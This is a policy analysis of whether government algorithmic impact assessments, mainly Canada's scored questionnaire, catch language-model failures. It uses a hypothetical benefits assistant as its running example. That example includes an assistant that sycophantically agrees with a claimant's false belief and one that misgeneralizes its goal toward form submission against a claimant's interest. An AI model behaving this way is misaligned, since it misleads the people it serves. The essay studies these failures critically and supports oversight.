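# Do government algorithmic impact assessments catch the failures of language model deployments?

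## Impact assessments, language models and four ways they fail

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review, usually a questionnaire, that a public agency completes about software before officials rely on it. The agency describes the system's purpose, whom it affects, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist. Some governments, including Canada's, score the answers and use the score to assign the system a risk tier, which determines the safeguards the agency must adopt. Agencies now complete these assessments for chatbots and drafting tools built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models fail in some ways that older government software rarely did. They make false statements in fluent prose, they agree with users who are mistaken, they may pursue the wrong goal competently,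 and their behaviour can change after launch. A questionnaire may not reveal any of these failures, because an official can complete it without asking the system a single question.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a US federal agency that plans a major project must first write a statement of the project's likely effects on the environment. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) traces the idea from that act to human rights, data protection, policing and surveillance. US agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments since the E-Government Act of 2002, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a similar document for high-risk processing of personal data. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact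 assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment that covers all of these: a structured process for considering what a proposed action would do to people and their environment "while there is still an opportunity to modify" or abandon it.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies do the same for "automated decision systems". The proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), had five parts. An agency would assess its existing and planned systems for unfairness, bias and other harms, tell the public about a system before acquiring it, take public comments, let outside researchers examine the system in use, and give the people affected a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Outside access was a deliberate departure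 from European data protection assessments, which Reisman and colleagues noted are not made public and have no built-in review by researchers. They also wanted monitoring to continue over time, suggested that agencies renew each assessment about every two years, and warned that without oversight the assessments could become a formality that agencies complete and then forget.

### What changes when the system writes text

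The 2018 proposal included sample wording for the systems an agency might cover. A school authority could list tools that evaluate individual teachers' performance, and a criminal justice agency could list tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Such tools were typical of the time, taking in facts about a person and returning a score, rank or category. Selbst builds his argument on similar cases: a discriminatory hiring algorithm, an unexplained loan denial and an unsafe medical system. Stahl and colleagues finished collecting their 38 AI impact assessments in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Most government forms have the same origins, and their questions about training data, bias between groups and rights of appeal suit software that scores or sorts people.

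A language model deployment is a different kind of system. It consists of a language model in use at an agency, together with its instructions, documents, interface and users. In an invented example, a benefits agency puts an advice assistant on its website. It rents the model from a vendor, writes two pages of instructions (stay on the subject of benefits, be polite, send hard cases to staff) and loads several hundred pages of official guidance. When a claimant types a question, software finds the passages that look most relevant and sends them to the model with the instructions and the question. The model then writes an answer.

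A risk score has a fixed range, so an auditor can compare past scores with what later happened and count the errors, but the assistant can produce any sentence, and somebody has to read each one and decide whether it is right. The agency did not train the model, cannot see much of how it works, and may not control when the vendor replaces it. Much of the assistant's behaviour also depends on parts that no programmer touches. For example, a clerk who edits a guidance page changes the advice that claimants receive. Two agencies that rent the same model therefore have different systems, and a vendor's tests of the model alone show little about how either system will perform. The 2018 proposal holds up well on this last point, since Reisman and colleagues insisted that an agency's definition of its "system" cover input data and the people who act on the outputs as well as the software.

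### The four failures and their nearest confusions

Hallucination is output that is false, or unsupported by the supplied sources, but presented as fact. For example, a claimant asks the benefits assistant how long she has to appeal. The guidance page correctly gives 30 days, but the assistant confidently answers 60, and she misses the deadline. She would also miss it if the legislature had cut the period from 60 days to 30 in April, nobody had updated the page, and the assistant had accurately repeated the page's 60. Updating the page would fix the second error but not the first, because in the first case the page was already right.

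*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep the two apart. Under its definition, judging whether an output hallucinates requires a reference for what counts as true, a statement of what the model could see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that reference and rule. The outdated answer therefore passes if the agency uses its guidance as the reference, but fails if it uses the law in force. So an error rate means little until the agency has named its reference. For an assistant that answers from documents, it seems best to check the answers against the documents and, separately, the documents against the law.

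Some papers define hallucination more broadly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) draws on a taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. That is reasonable when the model's own knowledge is out of date. An assistant that has no documents and was trained on text from before April would be stating a falsehood as fact if it answered 60. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and includes unverified statements, such as an answer about eligibility to vote that cites a source with too little information to confirm it.

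The words "presented as fact" exclude answers that admit doubt, such as "I am not sure, please ask a caseworker." *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "hallucination" for confident errors. It found that only 35% of 91 research papers with the word in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered the survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. An official who reads a hallucination rate in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask how the vendor counted answers that admitted doubt.

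*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to how developers train and grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. Giving the model documents helps, but Liu and colleagues point out that it can still misread the right passage.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. One claimant asks the benefits assistant whether an inheritance counts towards the savings limit, and the assistant correctly answers that it does. Another claimant writes that his sister works in benefits and is sure inheritances don't count, so he must be fine, and the assistant agrees with him. It could have been courteous by thanking him and acknowledging that the rule surprises many people, while still explaining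 that the inheritance counts. Testers can distinguish sycophancy from courtesy by changing the user's stated opinion, keeping the facts of the case the same, and checking whether the substance of the answer changes. The false answer to the second claimant is also a hallucination by the definition above, but a tester who words every question neutrally will never see it.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose the vendor tuned the assistant on conversations that ended in a submitted application, which it treated as a sign of success. Every claimant in those conversations qualified for the benefit, so "get the form submitted" and "get this person the right help" called for the same behaviour. After launch, a man uses the assistant who would lose a larger disability payment if he claimed.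 The assistant explains each box correctly and gets the claim submitted, so the failure lies in its goal rather than its competence.

Everything the assistant told him could be true, so a check for hallucination may find nothing. For systems that take actions, Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong beliefs about the situation from cases where the beliefs are right but the system ignores the goal. A model's "goal" is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour across many situations, which one transcript cannot establish. The same conversation could have happened because the documents lacked the rule about disability payments.

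Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour over time that comes from changes to the model, its instructions, its documents or its users' questions. In March the agency tests the assistant with 100 questions about savings, and it answers 95 correctly. In June the vendor replaces the model with a newer one. In July the agency repeats the test, and the assistant answers 80 correctly. Drift can also occur while the software and guidance stay the same. If a new rule brings in self-employed claimants with harder questions, the share of wrong answers may rise.

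Language models usually choose among likely continuations partly by chance, and this random variation is easy to mistake for drift. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Wording varies even more than correctness. Across settings that control how much chance enters, Kim and colleagues found that Llama models repeated the same text only 34% of the time, while the labels for correctness and type of error agreed 85% of the time. An answer that differs from last month's is therefore weak evidence of drift. The share of correct answers over many attempts is better evidence. If the true share stays at 95% and the answers are independent, most batches of 100 will contain between about 91 and 99 correct ones, so a fall to 93 could easily be chance, but a fall to 80 would need an explanation.

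### Five conditions for catching a failure

An impact assessment catches a failure if it leads someone to discover or measure the failure before it does harm, or soon after it begins. To do this for the benefits assistant, an assessment must meet five conditions.

1. The system is in scope. Reisman and colleagues saw the difficulty from both sides: a broad definition would oblige an agency to assess a spell-checker, and a narrow one would leave out systems that matter. The benefits assistant evaluates nobody and decides no claim. Under a definition modelled on scores for teachers and defendants, the agency could conclude in good faith that it owes no assessment at all.
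2. The form asks about the failure. A question about accuracy may lead an official to think of false answers. It is unlikely to lead one to think of the claimant with the confident sister.
3. The answer affects the tier or the duties. If "we have not checked" and "we checked and found errors in 2% of answers" have the same consequences, the agency has little reason to check.
4. Someone runs a test. The test has to be an evaluation, which means running the system on chosen inputs and scoring its outputs against a stated standard. An official can write that the assistant relies on official guidance, believe it, and be wrong about the appeal deadline.
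5. Someone repeats the test after changes. The two-year renewal in the 2018 proposal, with only a minimal update where nothing significant had changed, could leave the June model swap unexamined for many months. Drift in particular is invisible to a single test, because there is no earlier result to compare with it.

Failures can come to light even when the five conditions are not all met. An open-ended question might prompt an official to try the assistant and find a fault, and the assessment would deserve some credit for that. It would deserve none if a journalist found the wrong deadline without knowing that the form exists. Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee that the assessment will catch a failure either, because a badly flawed assistant could pass a test that consists of ten polite questions about office hours.

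### Whether detection is a fair standard

There is a serious case that these criticisms hold a questionnaire to the wrong standard. Selbst says the first goal of an impact assessment is to make developers think methodically about a system's effects before it goes into use, and the second is to record their decisions and reasons for accountability and later policy. He writes mainly about private firms, and he expects the first goal to succeed only in organisations that feel a social obligation beyond compliance. The record makes the exercise worthwhile whatever the organisation's motives. Stahl and colleagues likewise conclude from their review that AI impact assessments are best understood as a way to prompt reflection and discussion.

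In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that an assessment produces accountability only if the agency has to submit its account to a forum, such as a regulator, with the power to demand changes. The assessment measures "impacts", which stand in for the harms people suffer. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. Metcalf and colleagues also describe an "assessor's regress", in which an assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but finding out what those harms are requires an assessment. On this view, there is no complete list of harms to check a form against. And since an assessor often has to compare a forecast with an imagined world in which the project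 never happens, the work is "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". It would be unreasonable to fault an assessment for not measuring the effects of a project that doesn't exist yet, such as the traffic fumes from an unbuilt road.

The comparison with the road is imperfect, however, because the agency can test the benefits assistant before the public uses it. The assistant exists as soon as someone has connected the model to its instructions and documents, and the agency can then ask it a thousand questions before any claimant does. The regress is also less of a problem for the four named failures than for harm in general. An outsider can count wrong appeal deadlines without consulting the form, then check whether the form led anyone to count them.

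The scholars still want assessments to detect problems. Part of Selbst's first goal is to head off risks early. Metcalf and colleagues want the measured impacts to match actual harms as closely as possible, and they complain that existing proposals fall too far short of this. Reisman and colleagues wanted outside researchers to be able to "identify and detect problems". Detection also matters when a government uses the assessment score to decide which safeguards an agency must adopt. If false advice does not affect the score, the agency gets lighter duties than the risk warrants, however carefully its staff deliberated.

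So it is fair to hold the forms to both standards, and a form can meet one but not the other. Suppose the benefits agency publishes an assessment with the entry "the assistant may give wrong deadlines; we have not measured how often". That entry catches no failures, but it shows that somebody thought about the right problem, and it gives an auditor or a legislator a place to start. By Metcalf and colleagues' argument, though, it produces accountability only if it reaches someone with the power to make the agency change the assistant. They observe that in many privacy assessments, the agency that writes the document also judges whether it is adequate.

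## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a risk tier

Canada's federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they put certain automated systems into service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that oversees federal administration, sets this requirement in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and maintains the questionnaire. The requirement dates from April 2019, and the AIA's designers have since re-evaluated and updated it, according to *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). The score places a system in one of four risk tiers, called impact levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact).

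### Which systems need an AIA

The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client or help an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit or a benefit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or just a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision.

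In the guide's examples, a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action is in scope, but a "chatbot that directs a client to government websites" is not. A tool that summarises a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility needs an AIA, while one that summarises an unclassified news article for colleagues does not. Departments have completed AIAs for similar staff tools. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises disability claims, and Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) covers an assistant that searches and summarises pay policy.

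The invented benefits assistant fits neither chatbot example. It tells claimants how long they have to appeal and whether an inheritance counts, which is more than directing them to web pages. But no officer reads its answers, and it adds nothing to the file an officer later uses to decide a claim. If a claimant misses a deadline because of the assistant, she loses money even though no administrative decision was wrong. A department could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to complete an AIA. It could also argue the opposite, because the guide includes support "at any point in the decision-making process", and advice about whether to apply affects which claims officers see. The nearest example suggests that the assistant is exempt, but the government encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily when a system is out of scope.

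So whether a language tool needs an AIA depends on its connection to a decision, not on how likely it is to mislead someone. A staff tool needs one even though clients deal with a trained officer rather than the tool itself, while a public chatbot may not need one even if it advises thousands of people directly and nobody checks its answers.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, so a tax chatbot there would not need an AIA, whatever it did. Experiments on sample data are also exempt, but a pilot is covered if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

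### From answers to a percentage

Most answers are choices from a list, and many carry points. In one example from the introductory file of the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, a public copy of the tool's code, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance dated May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which covers the safeguards a department has or plans. An earlier edition listed 51 and 34. The points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

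| Section | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The mitigation questions produce a separate score of at most 77. If a department earns less than 80% of those points, its "current score" equals its raw score. If it earns 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. In symbols, with R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score:

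- current score = R, if M is below 61.6
- current score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The Secretariat then expresses the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Each tier spans about 42 points of the score.

The algorithm section can add at most 15 points to the raw score. Suppose a department replaces a rule-based eligibility checker with a language model, and this raises the algorithm score from zero to 15 while every other answer stays the same. A raw score of 60 becomes 75, which is 44% of the maximum raw score instead of 36%, and the system stays in Level II. The algorithm section changes the tier only when the other answers already put the score within 15 points of a boundary.

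The impact and data sections hold 107 of the 169 points, so the tier mostly reflects how much a decision matters to people and how sensitive the information is. This weighting is sensible because a wrong recommendation about someone's right to enter the country is worse than a wrong one about a fishing licence, whichever software produced it. But expected harm also depends on how often a system is wrong. Two tools that support the same decision with the same data can get the same score even if one errs in 1% of cases and the other in 20%.

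### What the 15% deduction can do

Suppose the benefits agency also builds a staff tool in which a language model reads each claim and recommends an outcome to an officer. The tool's raw score is 90, which is 53% of the maximum of 169 and puts it in Level III. The agency earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the threshold for a deduction, so the tool's current score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is in Level II. With 61 points, it would have received no deduction and stayed in Level III. If the boundary between the two levels is exactly half the maximum, the deduction moves any raw score from 85 to 99 down to Level II.

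Consultations, audit trails, appeal routes and privacy measures all count toward the 62 points, so the points need not come from safeguards against wrong recommendations. The agency can miss 15 points and still qualify for the deduction. The 37 questions on de-risking and mitigation are worth 67 points in total, or fewer than two each on average. An agency could probably admit that it has no monitoring and no log of changes to the model and still qualify.

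The Secretariat's guidance says of the mitigation measures that the directive lists for each tier that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This probably refers to measures that a department adopts after it has received its tier. For example, a department placed in Level III does not drop to Level II by arranging the required peer review. On a stricter reading, the raw score alone would set the tier, and the 90-point tool would remain in Level III however good its safeguards were. The Secretariat also says that a new AIA with updated information can change the level, which fits the first reading.

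Other published material confirms the 15% deduction but does not show whether it affects the tier. One filing from Public Services and Procurement Canada lists a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38 and a current score of 46, which is 54 less 15%, rounded. It does not show whether the raw or current score put the system in Level II. The introductory file to the code describes an assessment that combines the raw and mitigation scores, but it does not give the rule that converts the result into a tier. Reading the scoring code should settle the question, and so would completing the public questionnaire twice with risk answers worth 90 points, changing only the mitigation answers. Without either check, the fall to Level II is the more likely outcome, but it is not certain.

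A second instruction can lower the tier without any safeguards. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that cannot tell whether a safeguard exists gets no credit for it, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. If the team behind the staff tool does not know how badly a wrong recommendation would affect claimants' health, because nobody has looked into it, the team selects "little to no impact". If its unknown answers together remove six points, the raw score drops from 90 to 84, just under 50%, and the tool enters Level II with no mitigation points. If the team had investigated and found a serious risk, the tool would be in the higher tier.

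### What the tier changes

The Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties to the four levels, among others:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
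| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed revising the directive so that people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at Levels I and II, and would review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems in the lower tiers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page about the directive's review, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. The May 2026 guidance cites subsection numbers that differ from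 those in the 2023 text, so a revised directive is probably in force and some details in the table may have changed.

When the 90-point tool falls from Level III to Level II, the 2023 text no longer requires a human to make the final decision, the agency's deputy head to give approval, or the officers to have training courses. It still requires one peer reviewer. An agency that first planned the tool as an aid to officers could later let it decide claims alone, if the updated AIA still produced Level II.

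Projects at Levels II, III and IV need peer review under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into service. The January 2025 edition describes the review as an assessment of the integrity, technical soundness and ethics of the AIA and its supporting documents (Government of Canada, 2025). An expert who finds no error rate in the documents can ask for one, which is an advantage over self-assessment. But the reviewer may never use the tool, and if the department has not run an evaluation, the reviewer has only its description of the system to go on.

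### What the questions reveal about each failure

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of every question as of spring 2025. Questions on the live form may have changed since, but the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance describes the same 13 sections.

The questionnaire has no question about how often the system's outputs are false. Accuracy comes up in two questions. Question 9.5 is about the accuracy of the personal information that the system uses, but a model can misstate accurate information. Question 10.5 is about whether the people the department consulted raised significant concerns, and accuracy is one of the options listed. The answer could reveal a hallucination if one of those people had tried the system and noticed a false answer. However, departments complete their first AIA in the design phase, when there may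 be no system to try.

Several other questions address hallucination only indirectly. Question 11.4 asks for a documented process to manage the risk of "low quality, outdated or unreliable data". Such a process could catch an outdated guidance page, but not an assistant that misstates a correct one. Question 8.21 concerns the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, so it covers how serious an error is but not how often errors occur. Question 12.6 asks whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions. This is a poor safeguard against hallucination because a language model can write plausible reasons for a false answer as easily as for a true one.

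Question 8.16 does ask about testing. Before launch, the department must state whether it has assessed the system's performance for clients of different ages, races, languages and other characteristics, and whether it found differences. Question 8.17 asks the same about clients with disabilities. A department that took these questions seriously would have to run the system and score the results, and it might well discover false answers. But the result it has to report is whether performance differs between groups, so it would have no difference to report if an assistant gave everyone the wrong deadline.

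A reader of the completed form may not learn that the system writes text. The nearest capability on the list is "content generation", which the government defines as analysing large data sets to categorise, personalise and "serve specific content". That describes a system that chooses which article to show someone. Question 6.4 offers a choice between "discriminative" and "generative" models, and its examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes. Statisticians call these methods generative because they model how the data in each category arise, but people use both mainly to sort things into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Officials would therefore tick the same box for a chatbot and a naïve Bayes spam filter, and a reader could distinguish the two only from the official's answer to the open request to describe the model.

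The questionnaire has no question specifically about sycophancy. The closest is 12.14, on whether the system considers only information that is relevant to the decision. An official should answer "no" for an assistant that goes along with a claimant's mistaken belief about inheritances, but nothing in the question prompts the official to test for this by varying the belief. Under question 12.12, by contrast, basing the output on all the information the client provides counts as a safeguard, and that information includes the remark about the sister who works in benefits.

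Question 12.17 includes training on automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. With a sycophantic system, the officer also influences the output. An officer who suspects that a claim is dishonest might type that suspicion into the staff tool, receive a summary that stresses every inconsistency in the file, and treat it as independent support. This weakens the main protection at Levels III and IV, because the officer who makes the final decision is also the one the system agrees with. Training may make officers more careful, but it would need to cover this case.

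The questions come somewhat closer to covering goal misgeneralization, although none mentions it by name. In question 9.2, the department must say whether the training and testing data represent the clients the system serves. For the benefits assistant that helped a man claim a benefit and lose a larger disability payment as a result, the answer is no, because the vendor's data didn't include people who would lose by claiming. A department that explained this would have found the weakness, but one that rents its model may have no way of knowing what the data left out. It can answer "unsure" and explain why, which at least records the gap.

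Question 3.3 could also help, because it asks for population groups to which the system should not apply. An official who knew the disability rules might list people on the larger payment. Question 2.5 asks how the department will confine the system to the client needs it has identified, and questions 2.8 to 2.10 cover performance targets. If the target is completed applications and the need is the right benefit, a careful reader could notice that the assistant might meet the target without meeting the need. But these questions help only if someone foresees the problem. They do not lead anyone to test the assistant on cases where submitting a form conflicts with a good outcome, to see which one it pursues.

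The form handles drift better than other failures, but its most obvious question about drift is the weakest. Question 6.6 reads, "Will the algorithm continue to learn and evolve as it is used?" The Secretariat's 2026 description of the algorithm section keeps this wording, which suits software that adjusts itself with each new case. An agency that rents a language model can often truthfully answer no, because the model does not change between the vendor's releases. The answer is still no after the vendor replaces the model and a clerk rewrites a guidance page. Only departments that answered yes get the follow-up question about mechanisms to monitor the changes.

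The mitigation section, later in the questionnaire, has better questions. Question 12.4 asks about an up-to-date log of changes to "the model and the system", which on a broad reading includes the assistant's instructions and documents. Question 12.7 asks whether the audit trail identifies the exact version behind each decision, and question 12.11 covers procedures for recording modifications. With these records, an investigator could connect a run of bad recommendations in July to the model that arrived in June, if the vendor told the agency about the replacement. Question 12.19 asks every department whether it has "monitoring processes in place to detect changes in system performance over time" and, if so, whether it has a process for updating the system in response.

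Question 12.19 does not specify what to measure, how often, or against what earlier result. A department can answer yes if it repeats the same 100 test questions every month or if it counts complaints, although a claimant who received a confident wrong answer may never complain. It is also a mitigation question, so a "no" can at most contribute to the department losing its 15% deduction.

### Testing duties at every tier

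Canada also imposes some duties on every system in scope, even those at Level I, and these could catch failures too. The May 2026 guidance lists "testing and monitoring outcomes" among these duties. For the four failures, they may matter more than the tier, since no tier in the 2023 text adds a test of the system's outputs.

However, the testing duty specifies little. Under the 2023 text, departments must develop processes for testing the system's data and underlying model for "unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". False answers could count as such a factor, but a department that tested only for bias could plausibly believe it had complied. The 2024 proposal added the word "accuracy", which would make the duty much harder to read that way. It did not add a minimum number of test cases, a standard for judging answers or an acceptable error rate. It also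 kept the reference to the underlying model, so a department might rely on the vendor's tests of the model alone.

The monitoring duty requires departments to check outcomes on a schedule and guard against unintentional outcomes. The 2024 proposal would also require them to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides of the system, and to use these records to correct problems. For a staff tool, the override records could be valuable evidence. If officers reject 3% of recommendations in May and 12% in July, something has probably changed. But override records would be poor evidence of sycophancy, because officers have little reason to override a system that agrees with them.

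Another clause of the 2023 text could help with drift if departments were able to follow it. For proprietary software, departments must ensure that the supplier delivers every released version to them, and they must keep those versions safe. A department could then run the same questions through the old and new versions. But it is hard to see how this would work for a language model that runs on the vendor's computers.

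Departments must complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat lets each department set the schedule but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that have many users, operate in fast-changing environments or are rated Level III or IV.

Whether a vendor's new model triggers a review depends on how the department classifies the change. Under the scope guide, a significant modification calls for an updated AIA. The guide's examples, given for systems that predate the directive, include upgrading a system's analytical capabilities or changing the population it serves. Routine maintenance does not count, and neither does retraining that "does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning". The guide's examples of what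 does and does not count leave out edits to a chatbot's instructions or documents. The benefits agency noticed its assistant's decline after the June replacement only because it had repeated its test. Without that repeat test, it could have classified the replacement as maintenance and left the AIA unchanged.

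## What other governments' assessments ask

Canada's form scores an official's answers, and none of its tiers adds a test of the system's outputs. British departments must publish descriptions of their tools, the EU and the Netherlands base their assessments on fundamental rights, and Australian officials rate how likely and how serious each risk is. Only the US rules clearly require the agency itself to run the system and examine its outputs. Federal agencies must do this before launch, unless they conclude that the system is not "high-impact".

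### Legal status

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum officials usually call M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, and applies to executive departments and independent regulators, but not to national security systems. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including an impact assessment. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

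M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement in July 2026. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), under which M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict. An executive order in September told agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but existing legal definitions have not changed, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*.

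The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing a tool to the public. It is not an impact assessment, and a team can complete it without judging whether the tool is safe. The government first published it in November 2021, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The UK government (2024) dates the mandatory requirement to 6 February 2024, though it issued the detailed policy on scope only that December. The requirement covers central departments and some of their attached public bodies. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is only a recommendation for the broader public sector.

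Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which is binding law in every member state, requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement has probably become law, in which case no public body has to do the assessment yet.

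The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is older than the Act. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 to guide discussion among the officials, lawyers and data specialists on a project. In 2022, the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion calling for compulsory assessments of algorithms that make or inform decisions about people. But the government has mostly promoted FRAIA as a recommended tool, and no general law requires agencies to complete it.

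Australia's AI impact assessment tool is the newest of the five. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets federal digital policy, tested an early draft with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024 (*About the AI impact assessment tool*). Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* says that "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which include the main federal departments, must assess every use of AI covered by the government's AI policy. The DTA gave them time to prepare but urged them to start sooner if practicable.

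### Which systems are in scope

The benefits agency's two hypothetical systems show how much the scope rules differ. The public assistant advises claimants, and the staff tool reads a claim and recommends an outcome to an officer. Canada requires an assessment for the staff tool but may not require one for the public assistant.

In the UK, both belong in the register. According to Knowledge Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the standard is most relevant to tools that have "a significant influence" on decisions with a public effect, or that "directly interact with the general public". The assistant meets the second criterion whether or not it makes decisions.

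Australia reaches the same result in a similar way. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists five criteria, any one of which is enough. The assistant meets one because the public may use it or be significantly affected by it "without human review". The staff tool meets another because it uses personal data. The Australian policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checks and internet searches with AI features, which addresses the spell-checker problem that Reisman and colleagues raised in 2018.

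The American test is harder to apply, because an official could reasonably read it as covering the assistant or not. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses covers the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits as well as decisions about them. That could describe the assistant, since a claimant who gets wrong advice may never apply. But the presumption depends on the AI being a principal basis for something the *agency* does, and the assistant's answers mainly affect what claimants do. An official who decides that a use on the list is not high-impact has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

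Whether the staff tool counts as high-impact depends largely on how the officer reviews its output. OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Kupor, OPM's director, accepts this but gives agencies a reading that would exempt many staff tools. In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. On this reading, an agency can use AI to summarise applicants' documents and propose which applicants fall short of the minimum qualifications without adopting the seven practices. In Canada, a tool is in scope even if it only produces a summary that helps an officer decide.

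Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the guidance was generally a positive step but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he pointed out that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not receive the label. He also noted that a number of agencies had used similar logic in their most recent public AI inventories.

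The objection is sound, although Kupor's conditions are stricter than the main conclusion suggests. If officials in practice approve outputs without checking the underlying record, the use is high-impact regardless of the official procedure. For résumé screening, the agency also has to establish accuracy "through sampling and quality assurance". An agency that followed these conditions carefully would do some testing even for a tool it had classed as not high-impact.

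The agency classifies the tool before it knows how officers will behave. An officer with 60 files to clear by Friday may stop opening the original documents but still write a plausible reason for each decision. OPM's interpretation covers only hiring and is not an official OMB determination, so it does not bind a benefits agency. But a benefits agency could easily use the same reasoning.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the staff tool is probably in scope. The agency might claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks if the tool only sorted documents. The assistant doesn't evaluate anyone, so Article 27 probably doesn't cover it, although another article requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. FRAIA has no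 comparable threshold, so a Dutch team can choose whether to use it for either system.

### Whether the answers set a tier

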